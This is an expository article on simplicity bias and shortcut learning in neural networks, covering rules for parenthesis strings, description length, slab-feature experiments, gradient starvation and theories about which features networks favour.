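# When simplicity bias makes neural networks learn shortcuts instead of general rules

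## Features, shortcuts and what makes a rule simple

Simplicity bias is the observed tendency of trained neural networks to fit data with simple functions. A large network can represent a vast number of functions that agree on its training examples but differ elsewhere, and training usually ends at one of the simpler ones. Machine-learning researchers use this tendency to explain both why networks answer correctly on new inputs and why they commonly fail by relying on shallow cues. For example, a network may score almost perfectly in testing by relying on the grass behind cows, then go wrong when a cow stands on a beach. Whether simplicity bias can explain both outcomes depends on what "simple" means and on which inputs the simple function has to get right.

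### Training and testing

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a string of symbols, into an output. Its many adjustable numbers are called parameters. In a classification task, the output is a label such as "cow" or "true". Training begins with random parameters. The network computes labels for a batch of examples, a loss function measures how far those labels are from the correct ones, and an optimizer changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the classic optimizer, repeats this cycle over many random batches until the loss stops falling.

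Training examples come from a source called the training distribution, such as photographs on a website, X-ray scans from a few hospitals, or the output of a random generator. Developers usually hold out a random share of the examples and measure the network's accuracy on them. This reveals whether the network has only memorized its training examples, but not whether it has learned a rule that works on everything the source produces and fails on everything else, because the held-out examples come from the same source. Detecting such a rule requires off-distribution inputs, which the training distribution never or almost never produces.

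A feature is a property of the input that helps to predict the label, such as a color, a shape or a count. Most inputs have several. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only color labels most pictures correctly but gets polar bears wrong. A classifier that uses shape labels nearly all of them correctly, but it needs a much more complicated boundary between the two classes.

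### Three rules for strings of parentheses

Strings of parentheses make the same situation exact, since anyone can check their properties by counting. Take three rules that label a string true or false:

- FIRST-SYMBOL: true if the string begins with an open parenthesis.
- EQUAL-COUNT: true if the string has as many open as close parentheses.
- NESTED: true if the parentheses pair up properly. Reading from the left, the close parentheses never outnumber the open ones, and at the end the two counts are equal.

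In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks on such strings. Half the strings in their training set satisfy both EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED and the other half satisfy neither, so the set contains no strings with equal counts in the wrong order.

| String | FIRST-SYMBOL | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | Possible in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
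| `(())` | true | true | true | yes |
| `(()` | true | false | false | yes |
| `))(` | false | false | false | yes |
| `)(()` | false | true | false | no |
| `())(` | true | true | false | no |

FIRST-SYMBOL is a heuristic, a rule that is easy to compute but right on only some inputs. It labels a string true if the string begins with an open parenthesis. Every properly nested string does, so the heuristic labels all the true strings correctly. It also labels about half of the false strings correctly, so it is about 75 percent accurate on a training set divided evenly between the two labels. It fails on strings like `(()`, which begins with an open parenthesis but is not properly nested.

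EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED both fit every training string. The loss depends only on the labels that a network gives to training inputs, so a network that computes EQUAL-COUNT and a network that computes NESTED can have exactly the same loss. They also get the same score on a test set from the same source, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The training data omits many strings on which the rules disagree. Of the 184,756 strings with ten open and ten close parentheses, the rules agree only on the 16,796 (one in eleven) that are properly nested. Adding a single example such as `)(()` with the label "false" would rule out EQUAL-COUNT for a learner that has to fit every example.

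If the designers intended proper nesting, then NESTED is the general rule, meaning the intended rule, which stays correct on inputs unlike those in training. The training strings don't determine which rule is the general one. If the designers had wanted a counter, EQUAL-COUNT would be the general rule, and a network that computed NESTED would be wrong. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call such a setting underspecified because several features each allow perfect accuracy on the training set. They add that an adversary who chose the real task after training could always make the network fail by picking a feature it had not used. Choosing between the rules requires further information, either from examples that distinguish them or from the learner's built-in preference for one kind of rule.

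### The term "shortcut learning"

The common name for this kind of failure, "shortcut learning", dates from 2020, when Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues published *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They used the term to group problems that researchers had studied separately, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner). Their examples come from the image classifiers and early language models of the 2010s. In one, a network that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

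In a toy example, they also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use location, although shape would also have separated the classes, as would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where location no longer predicted the class.

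Geirhos and colleagues sort rules by the tests they pass, and the parentheses example fits their scheme well. FIRST-SYMBOL fails on the training examples. A list of the training strings with their labels passes on those examples but fails on new strings from the same distribution, which is overfitting. EQUAL-COUNT passes both tests but fails on strings from a different distribution, which they call a shortcut. NESTED passes all three tests.

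Their definition does not mention simplicity, so a complicated rule that fails off-distribution would also count as a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition and starts from the 2020 usage. An explanation based on simplicity bias needs a narrower definition, in which a shortcut is a rule that fits the training data exactly or nearly, is simpler than the general rule, and fails on inputs where the two disagree. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) formalize this definition in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, measuring simplicity in bits.

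### Measuring simplicity in bits

The description length of a rule is the number of bits needed to state it in a given code, meaning the language used to describe rules. In Python, for example, FIRST-SYMBOL takes 9 characters, `s[0]=='('`, and EQUAL-COUNT takes 26, `s.count('(')==s.count(')')`. NESTED takes about 40 characters, enough for a short program that repeatedly deletes adjacent pairs `()` and checks whether anything remains. At eight bits per character, the lengths are 72, 208 and about 320 bits.

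A more skilled programmer might shorten these programs. Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, removes this dependence on skill. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object or, for a rule, computes it, in some fixed general-purpose programming language. No algorithm can calculate this length for every rule, but the length of any program that computes a rule is an upper limit, so 320 bits is an upper limit for NESTED in Python.

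Few rules can have short descriptions. Yang and colleagues require that, for any code, the sum of 2<sup>−L</sup> over all rules is at most 1, where L is the length of each rule's description. This is the condition for a code in which no complete description is the beginning of another. At most 2<sup>k</sup> rules can therefore have a length of k bits or less. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the Kolmogorov complexity of most strings is extremely close to their length, so most strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

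The same quantity serves as a weighting of rules before any data come in. A simplicity prior gives each rule f a weight that halves with every additional bit of its description length L(f):

w(f) ∝ 2<sup>−L(f)</sup>

Ray Solomonoff introduced the best-known version in the 1960s. The survey *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes one way to arrive at it, by feeding a universal computer a program made of fair coin flips. Each program of L bits has probability 2<sup>−L</sup>. The Solomonoff prior of an output is the sum of these probabilities over all programs whose output begins with it, and the shortest programs contribute most. Nobody can compute this prior exactly either.

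When length is measured in Python, EQUAL-COUNT is 112 bits shorter than NESTED, so its starting weight is 2<sup>112</sup> (about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup>) times as large. Each observation eliminates the rules it contradicts. FIRST-SYMBOL starts with the largest weight of the three, but the first `(()` labelled "false" eliminates it. EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED predict every training label equally well, so the ratio between their weights stays the same however many training strings are observed.

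Which rule is simpler depends on the language used to describe them, especially when the rules are this short. Formal grammars, which describe a set of strings by the substitutions that generate it, are another reasonable language. A grammar for the properly nested strings is `S→(S)S|ε`, where ε stands for the empty string, and it takes eight symbols. The usual grammar for strings with equal counts, `S→(S)S|)S(S|ε`, takes thirteen because it has to allow pairs in either order. NESTED is therefore the simpler rule in this notation, although EQUAL-COUNT is simpler in Python.

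Under the invariance theorem, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) compares LISP with Python and remarks that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. The competing rules a classifier could learn may not be long enough for that. Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), expected estimates from reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits. That is more than the 112-bit gap between EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED in Python.

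Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, point out that the length of a rule depends on the learning algorithm, because knowledge built into the algorithm's basic operations makes some rules shorter to state. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that which rule is simplest depends on settings such as a network's depth. The claim that networks learn the simplest rule is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the code used to measure a rule's length, which for a network is neither Python nor a grammar.

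### Two arguments from one premise

Why should a short rule be more likely to be right? On the training distribution there is a proof, which Yang and colleagues give for an idealized learner that returns the shortest rule consistent with n random examples. A rule that errs on a fraction ε of inputs has a chance of at most (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> of getting all n examples right by luck, which is less than e<sup>−εn</sup>. There are few short rules, so few short rules have the opportunity to be lucky. Adding up the chances over all rules, with each one's share of the permitted risk δ set by 2<sup>−L</sup>, gives the bound

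error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where L is the length of the rule that the learner returns. With 10,000 training strings and 95 percent confidence, the Python lengths guarantee an error below about 1.5 percent for EQUAL-COUNT and 2.2 percent for NESTED. (A proper code would add a few bits to mark where each program ends.) The shorter rule has the better guarantee. The guarantee covers new strings from the same source and is silent about `)(()`.

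In the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) offers an optimistic hypothesis that deep learning works because training in effect searches for simple programs that explain the data, much as Solomonoff's ideal learner would. In one example, a small network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, training on about 30 percent of all possible pairs. A table of the answers to those pairs would take about 26,000 bits, while the expression `(a+b)%113` takes 72 and is right for every pair, including the 70 percent left out of training. A learner that favors short descriptions will abandon the table for a compact algorithm, a short procedure that computes the right answer for every input. Furman leaves open whether "simplicity" is quite the right word for what training favors.

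Shah and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. If several features predict the label, a learner that favors simplicity will settle on the simplest and ignore the rest, even if the simplest is not the one that matters. A learner trained to tell swans from bears will use color, and so label a polar bear a swan. Marty and colleagues therefore call simplicity bias "a double-edged sword". Both sides agree that training favors simple functions, but they disagree about what sort of rule is simple.

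In an example from Yang and colleagues, the task is to accept strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains every string of 0s and 1s up to length four. Only `01` and `0011` are correct, so a rule that just lists these two strings fits the training set perfectly. In Python the list takes 17 characters and a general test about 29, so the list is the shorter rule, even though it wrongly rejects `000111`. If the training set is extended to length eight, the list grows to 37 characters and the general test stays the same length, so a preference for short rules now favors the general test. Longer training strings of the same kind don't change which rule is shorter in the parentheses case, because EQUAL-COUNT is a procedure of fixed length and remains the shorter rule in Python however many strings the training set holds.

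## How the simplest feature displaces the others during training

Gradient descent does not compute the length of a rule, so it takes experiments to find out whether it learns the simpler of two rules. These experiments need data whose features researchers know exactly and can rank by simplicity. Shah and colleagues built such data in 2020, and several later papers reuse it.

### Features made of slabs

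In their synthetic datasets, each input is a list of numbers, usually 50, and each number is one feature. A linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one threshold at zero separates the classes. A k-slab feature divides the number line into k stretches with alternating labels. In a 3-slab feature, for example, the negative examples lie around zero with positive examples on both sides, so a classifier needs two thresholds. A 5-slab feature needs four and a 7-slab feature needs six.

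Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the fewest linear pieces a classifier using only that feature needs to reach the best possible accuracy. This count is cruder than description length but ranks these features in the same order, because each additional threshold takes more bits to describe. They also rotate the data at random before training so that no single input to the network carries a feature by itself.

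Every feature described so far predicts the label perfectly, so accuracy alone cannot show which one a network uses. To find out, researchers randomize a feature. They replace its value in each test example with its value from another example, chosen at random, and leave the label and the other features alone. The feature keeps its usual range of values but loses its connection to the label. With swans and bears, this would mean shuffling the colors among the pictures while leaving the shapes in place. If accuracy drops to 50 percent, the network depended on the feature. If accuracy and the network's score for each example both stay the same, its output does not depend on the feature.

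The first dataset combines one linear feature with 49 5-slab features. Results are given in AUC, which is 1 when every positive example scores above every negative one and about 0.5 when the order is random. In fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, randomizing the linear feature reduced the AUC from 1 to about 0.5, while randomizing all 49 slab features at once left it at 1. In the fully connected networks whose scores were plotted, randomizing the slabs did not change the scores either, so the slabs added nothing to the networks' confidence.

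A second dataset has one 5-slab feature and 49 features with 7 slabs each. Networks trained on it used the 5-slab feature, even though 5-slab features had no influence in the first dataset. The networks can therefore learn 5-slab features, and fail to use them only when a simpler feature is available.

A network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear feature even when it was trained with 249 complex ones as well. Lack of data or capacity cannot be the reason, because networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature reached 100 percent accuracy with the slabs. Shah and colleagues got the same result when they varied the optimizer, the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input), the size of the initial weights, and two common remedies for overfitting, dropout and weight decay.

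### Digits joined to photographs

To get closer to real data, Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits from MNIST with small color photographs from CIFAR-10. Each image in one class combines a zero with a car, and each image in the other combines a one with a truck. GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, can tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy using the photographs alone. But when Shah and colleagues trained GoogLeNet and three other standard architectures on the joined images, all four classified them almost perfectly and made no use of the photographs. Randomizing the digits lowered the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is about chance, while randomizing the photographs left it at 1.00. Other pairs of digits and photographs gave the same result. If the goal were to classify cars and trucks, the digit rule would be a shortcut.

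Comparing the simplicity of digits and photographs is less exact than comparing slabs. Nobody has counted the linear pieces in a boundary between cars and trucks, so calling the digits simpler is a judgment by analogy, though a fairly safe one. The digits also predict the label better than the photographs do. A network that uses the digits makes almost no mistakes on the training distribution, so it has almost nothing to gain there from the photographs.

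Later replications found the same pattern. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, trained a small vision transformer, a type of network that the 2020 experiments did not include. Its accuracy was 99.85 percent on ordinary test images, 48.05 percent with the digits randomized and 99.85 percent with the photographs randomized. Adding a penalty to the loss for functions that bend sharply between training examples hardly changed these accuracies. This was expected because the penalty favors simple functions, and the digit rule is simple.

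Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used a four-layer network and a harsher test that replaces the digit in each image with one from the opposite class. The error rose to nearly 100 percent, while replacing the photographs in the same way had no effect. Training with Muon, a recent optimizer that gives relatively more weight to weaker directions in the gradient, did not make the network use the photographs either.

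### A simple feature that is less reliable

In all these cases, preferring the simple feature does not reduce accuracy on the training distribution. Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which it does. For 10 percent of the examples, the linear feature takes a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the label. A threshold at zero classifies half of those examples correctly by chance, so the feature is 95 percent predictive. The other 49 features are 7-slab, each 100 percent predictive. The researchers trained six sizes of network on 40,000 examples, tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each size, and kept the combination that did best on held-out data.

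| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with the linear feature randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98.4% | 94.0% | 49.8% |
| 1 | 200 | 99.8% | 94.9% | 49.8% |
| 1 | 300 | 99.5% | 94.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.9% | 94.5% | 49.8% |
| 2 | 200 | 99.7% | 94.6% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 300 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 49.8% |

Any one of the slab features was enough to classify every example correctly, and networks of these sizes reached about 100 percent accuracy when the linear feature was absent. With the linear feature present, none got past 95 percent. Accuracy therefore fell even on the training distribution, where simplicity bias is supposed to protect it.

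A threshold on the linear feature misclassifies about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples. The networks reached training accuracies of 98.4 to 99.9 percent, so they must have fitted between two thirds and nearly all of these exceptions in a way that did not generalize, even though a list of exceptions takes more bits than a slab rule. After the networks memorized these exceptions, little loss remained to push them toward the slabs. Shah and colleagues note that their search does not rule out some other setting of gradient descent that would find the slab features.

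### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, which raises accuracy when the networks make different mistakes. On a dataset with only 5-slab features, which are equally simple, networks with different random starting weights learned to use different features. Ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by about 15 and 20 percent, respectively. Shah and colleagues compared this with a dataset that has clean 7-slab features and a linear feature that is uninformative for half of the examples, and therefore 75 percent predictive. Every network used the linear feature and failed on the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75 percent accuracy.

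There was more reason to expect adversarial training to work. It trains a network on inputs that an attacker has altered, within a set limit, to make the network fail. A network that relies on one feature is easier to fool than one that uses many, because the attacker has to alter only that feature. When Shah and colleagues computed a single small alteration that would fool a network on most inputs, more than 99 percent of it was in the simplest feature.

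One experiment used adversarial training on data with ten 5-slab features, which have narrow gaps between the classes, and ten more complex 7-slab features, which have wide gaps. A classifier that used all twenty could withstand input alterations of size 0.62. Networks with 1,000 units per layer withstood alterations of up to 0.25 by combining several 5-slab features. From 0.30 upward, the 5-slab features are no longer sufficient, but the networks did not learn to use the 7-slab features either. Training failed completely, and accuracy fell to 50 percent.

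On the joined images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about zero to between 98 and 99 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks still did not use the photographs. This is hard to check because their table lists accuracies near 50 percent for randomized photographs, which, if the heading is correct, would mean the networks did use the photographs. A mislabeled column seems the most likely explanation, given the other results.

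### Why the first steps grow only the linear weight

The cause is easiest to see in a simplified dataset that Shah and colleagues use for a proof. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number in the input is a linear feature, x<sub>1</sub>, which equals y. The second is a 3-slab feature, x<sub>2</sub>, which is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones. The remaining d − 2 numbers are noise. Either feature alone determines the label, but the average product of the feature and the label is 1 for x<sub>1</sub> and 0 for x<sub>2</sub>.

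| Share of examples | y | x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | y·x<sub>1</sub> | y·x<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | | | 1 | 0 |

These averages matter because the gradient is computed from the same products. The network in the proof has one hidden layer of k units. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive; otherwise the unit is off and outputs zero. The network multiplies the output of unit j by a fixed number v<sub>j</sub>, which is either +1/√k or −1/√k, and adds up the results to get its score f(x). The loss for an example is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), so an example stops contributing once its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

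The initial weights are tiny, so all scores start near zero and every example contributes. A training step of size η then changes the weight of unit j on feature i by

η · v<sub>j</sub> · (average of y·x<sub>i</sub>, with zero for every example where the unit is off).

A unit with random weights is on for about half of the examples. For the linear feature, y·x<sub>1</sub> is 1 in all of them, so every step changes the unit's weight on x<sub>1</sub> by about η·v<sub>j</sub>/2, always in the same direction. For the slab feature, examples with x<sub>2</sub> = +1 and x<sub>2</sub> = −1 push the weight on x<sub>2</sub> in opposite directions. The unit is on for almost equal numbers of each, so the pushes almost cancel.

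They do not cancel completely, because a unit that starts with a small positive weight on x<sub>2</sub> is on slightly more often when x<sub>2</sub> = +1. The net push that remains is about 0.4 percent of the push on the linear weight when there are 10,000 input dimensions, according to the gradient formulas in the proof. In units with a positive v<sub>j</sub>, it enlarges the existing slab weight, and a larger weight then gets a larger push. This is presumably how networks learn slab features when no linear feature competes with them.

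When the data has a linear feature, it limits this growth, because the linear weight soon determines when a unit is on. Units with a positive v<sub>j</sub> acquire a positive linear weight. They are then on for all positive examples, and the pushes from those with x<sub>2</sub> = +1 and those with x<sub>2</sub> = −1 cancel. Units with a negative v<sub>j</sub> acquire a negative linear weight and are on only for negative examples, where x<sub>2</sub> is 0 and there is no push. For small steps and exact averages, the formulas for the two weights together imply that a slab weight grows by a factor of at most √e, about 1.65, over the whole process.

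Meanwhile the scores grow by about η/4 per step in the right direction. After 4/η steps (40 steps if η is 0.1), they reach size 1, the loss is zero and training stops. Other common losses never reach exactly zero, but their gradient shrinks as the loss falls, which slows the learning of every other feature. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation.

Training favors the linear feature because it rises and falls with the label, so each example pushes its weight in the same direction. Nothing in this process compares the complexity of two rules. The first-step calculation explains why training favors a linear feature over a slab feature, but not why it favors a 5-slab feature over a 7-slab feature. Both slab features are symmetric around zero, so their average products with the label are both zero. Shah and colleagues also chose the slab frequencies so that positive and negative examples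 have the same variance, which removes the next most obvious signal.

If the linear feature dominates because of its head start, a network that already uses slab features should behave differently. Researchers tested this by training a network on 7-slab features alone, blending its weights with varying proportions of random ones, and continuing training after replacing one of the unused slab features with a linear feature. When random weights made up half or more of the blend, the network ended up using only the linear feature. With a smaller random share, it still depended on the slabs, though much less than before. Even the unblended network, which had already learned to classify with the slabs, began using the linear feature as well. The starting weights therefore affect which features the network uses, but learning the slabs first only partly preserves its reliance on them.

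### What the theorems say

Theorem 1 of Shah and colleagues makes the calculation rigorous for inputs with many dimensions. It assumes small random initial weights and a number of training examples that is at least of order d². The number of hidden units can be as large as roughly d², far more than the task requires. After about 4/η steps, the following holds with high probability:

- The test error is at most one over a power of d, so the network classifies new examples from the same source almost perfectly.
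- Every unit's weight on the linear feature has a size close to 2/√k.
- Every unit's weight on the slab feature is at most of order 1/(√(dk)·log d), hardly more than its random starting value.

The linear weight is therefore larger by a factor of order √d (√d is 100 for 10,000 dimensions), up to logarithms. According to Shah and colleagues, the result also holds when the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the slab feature does. A small change to the linear feature is then enough to flip the network's answer, even though a network that used the slab feature could tolerate a much larger change.

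That theorem covers a single artificial distribution and a short training run, so the network might still learn the slab feature later, under a loss that keeps changing the weights. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) studied the end of training for a much broader family of data. Their theorem assumes that the features are independent given the label, and that one of them, the linear feature, separates the classes with a single threshold and a sufficiently wide gap. It also assumes that no other feature can do so, but that at least one separates the classes with a more complicated boundary. If training of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, and some technical conditions hold, the resulting network is a function of the linear feature alone, however many other features there are.

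Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in 2020 that such a network converges to the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the one whose least confident correct answer is as confident as possible for a given total size of weights. Morwani and colleagues show that this classifier puts all its weight on the linear feature, because a slab feature needs more units to produce the same confidence. In this setting, training for longer would therefore not make the network use the complex features.

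They also propose a definition of simplicity bias that does not require a list of features. A network qualifies if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, and a second network trained on the inputs with those directions removed still reaches high accuracy. Without the second condition, the definition could include networks that had only discarded noise.

This definition allows tests on ordinary photographs. Morwani and colleagues took ResNet-50, an image classifier already trained on a large collection of photographs, and froze its weights. They used its 2,048 internal outputs as the input to a small network with 100 hidden units. Their datasets included Imagenette, which has photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, and Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water.

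| Dataset | Directions | Accuracy | Accuracy with everything else randomized | Accuracy with those directions randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.05% | 89.94% | 49.53% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.52% | 75.89% | 9.33% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.88% | 91.47% | 62.51% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.69% | 94.15% | 55.20% |

At most ten of the 2,048 directions in ResNet-50's output accounted for nearly all of the accuracy, and a second network trained on the remaining directions still did well. This is the best evidence that the effect also occurs outside artificial data, but it comes from a small network on top of a large frozen one. A single direction in ResNet-50's output may already represent something as complicated as the shape of a bird, so the few directions that the small network uses are not necessarily shortcuts.

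Both theorems also require a feature that separates the classes perfectly with one threshold. Real cues are seldom that reliable, since there is usually but not always grass behind a cow. The theorems also assume that features are independent given the label, but real features depend on one another, as color and shape do in animals. Both theorems cover only networks with a single hidden layer, because nobody has an equally complete account of how deeper networks train. Using these results to explain why real classifiers fail also requires assuming that the features that fail off-distribution tend to be simple, which Shah and colleagues state as a hypothesis.

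### When networks learn the complex feature after all

A cue can predict the label perfectly and still not displace the intended feature. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports experiments with pairs of joined images in which one half was the intended feature and the other half a perfectly predictive cue. When the experimenters blanked out the cue, networks kept more than 98 percent accuracy if the cue was harder to learn than the intended feature, but fell to about 50 percent if it was easier. This supports the ranking by difficulty, and it means a harmless-looking cue can be a problem for one task and irrelevant for another.

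Randomization tests show whether a network's output depends on a feature, but a network may compute a feature in its inner layers and give it no weight in the output. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tests for this by keeping all but the last layer of a trained network and training a new last layer on data in which the cue no longer reliably predicts the label. If the retrained network classifies well, the earlier layers must have computed the complex feature. The earlier layers had computed it with high accuracy when the cue predicted less than 100 percent of the training labels, or when the gap in complexity was smaller than that between digits and photographs.

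When the cue predicts the label perfectly and is much simpler than the other features, the network retains much less information about those features. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a new last layer raised accuracy on joined images from 49.24 to 68.12 percent, compared with 87.75 percent for a baseline network. The loss was mostly in fine distinctions, as the same kind of network could still tell broad categories such as vehicles and animals apart with 96.83 percent accuracy, close to the baseline's 98.30 percent. Yunis trained a classifier to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of networks that relied only on the digits. It reached 65 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That figure probably overstates how much the networks retained, because the classifier was almost as large as the network itself.

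Yunis also got the same small network to learn from the photographs without changing the data. After each training run, the method records the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix, then trains a fresh network that cannot use any of the directions recorded so far. In the first run, the two strongest directions of the first layer looked like detectors for the digits zero and one. Later runs used finer and finer detail in the digits. Once little of the digits was left, the networks used the photographs, and swapping cars and trucks then produced error rates above 70 percent. Evidently the network could learn something from the photographs, but the digits had prevented it from doing so. On larger image classifiers, however, the method was barely better than training several networks independently (30.4 against 29.8 percent accuracy on a related task), apparently because the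 new networks learned the same features again in rearranged form.

The evidence on noisy cues is harder to reconcile. *Freeze then Train* (2022) varied the noise in both halves of joined images, where noise means the share of labels that a feature cannot predict. Ordinary training improved the network's representation of the intended feature when that feature was less noisy than the cue, and harmed the representation when the feature was noisier. The slab features in Shah and colleagues' noisy experiment had no noise, so the networks should have learned them, but they did not. Two differences between the studies probably explain this. First, *Freeze then Train* retrained the last layer before testing, which can reveal features that are present in a network but don't affect its output. Second, the slabs' averages and variances contain no signal for gradient descent to use, whereas photographs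 of cars and trucks probably differ in average color and layout, which gives training something to start from. If so, the 7-slab result is close to a worst case, and a cue that is right 95 percent of the time would do less damage in most image tasks.

The outcome also depends on how long training lasts. *Complexity Matters* (2024) followed networks as they learned a simple cue and a complex intended feature, and found that largely separate groups of units handled the two. The network learned the cue first. Its progress on the cue leveled off when its output began to correlate more strongly with the intended feature than with the cue. But when the cue was highly predictive in training, the units that computed it kept large weights even after extended training, so the network had added the complex feature while retaining the simple one. Marty and colleagues found a similar shift from simple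 shortcuts to complex features as the dataset grew. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues steered networks toward different image features by changing the activation function.

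## Which features are simple for a network

Counting thresholds ranks slab features exactly, but it cannot rank color against shape. Researchers have proposed several other measures of simplicity. Some apply to the rule itself, such as its compressed length. Others also depend on the network: how many settings of its weights compute the rule, how easily a feature can be read from it before training, or how many training examples the network needs. These measures often agree, but when they don't, the prediction of which feature a network will use depends on the measure chosen.

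### Training sets with several equally good features

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tests which features networks use when several features each determine the label perfectly in training. One dataset contains simple drawings that vary in color, shape, scale (size) and orientation. In training, these features always change together, so one class might contain only large red triangles and another only small blue squares. The test images combine the features freely, so a network's answer for a small red triangle shows whether it uses scale, or instead uses color or shape.

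The researchers scored each network several times on the same test images, each time treating a different feature as the correct answer. With three classes, a network that uses only color scores 100 percent when color is the correct answer and 33.3 percent for every other feature. They trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network called ResNet20 and a vision transformer, ten times each with different initial weights. All three relied overwhelmingly on color. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When color no longer predicted the label, the networks relied mostly on scale.

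On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No single feature dominated the way color had, and the three together did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training. The networks must also have used something in the photographs that the dataset does not label.

Scimeca and colleagues tested whether this order follows Kolmogorov complexity. Because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, they instead found the narrowest ResNet20 that could fit each feature's labels with less than 1 percent training error, and counted its parameters. Color needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600, and orientation more than 273,000, the largest size they tried. ResNet20 used the features in the same order. The count is only a rough upper limit on complexity, since a smaller network might be able to represent a rule even if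 gradient descent fails to find it.

### The share of parameter space that computes a rule

Why would a network with plenty of parameters use the feature that needs the fewest? Scimeca and colleagues draw on a theory that Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis published in 2019. Suppose someone sets all the weights of a network at random, as at the start of training, and records which function the network computes. The probability of getting a function f, written P(f), is the share of parameter space that implements f. According to the theory, this share is limited by the function's complexity K(f):

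P(f) ≲ 2<sup>−aK(f)+b</sup>

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this on functions that give a yes-or-no answer for every string of seven bits. Each function is a list of 128 answers, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>) of them. Among 100 million random networks, some functions turned up again and again, and their lists of answers compress well. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly no two of these networks would compute the same one. The researchers measured compression with a Lempel-Ziv method, which reads through a string and counts the new patterns it finds.

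The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>, while the share of random networks that compute each one falls at about the same rate. A random network is therefore about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using larger random weights in networks with tanh activations. The simplest functions still had about 10<sup>25</sup> times the average share, but after training on 64 of the 128 inputs, these networks did significantly worse on the other 64 than networks with the stronger bias when the correct function was simple. A bias toward simplicity therefore has to be strong enough to offset the growing number of complex functions.

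The share of weight settings that compute a function, P(f), affects whether a network learns a shortcut if training works roughly like drawing random weights until the network fits the data. The chance of ending at any function that fits would then be proportional to its P(f). If a thousand times as many weight settings compute the color rule as the shape rule, training would end at the color rule a thousand times as often. Mingard and colleagues report that stochastic gradient descent follows these proportions to a first approximation.

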